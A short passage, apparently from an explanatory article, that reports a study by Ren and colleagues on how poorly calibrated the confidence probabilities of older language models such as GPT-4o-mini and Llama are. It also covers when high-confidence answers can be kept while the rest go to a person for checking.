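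The older models in Ren and colleagues' study give some evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Their probabilities were poorly calibrated, with median calibration errors of 24 points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama. On many tasks, nearly all the probabilities were too high or nearly all were too low. Answers with probabilities close to 0 or 1 were still more likely to be right on many tasks, so a user could keep those and have a person check the rest. But this worked best on tasks where the model was accurate. On its weakest tasks, its confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.
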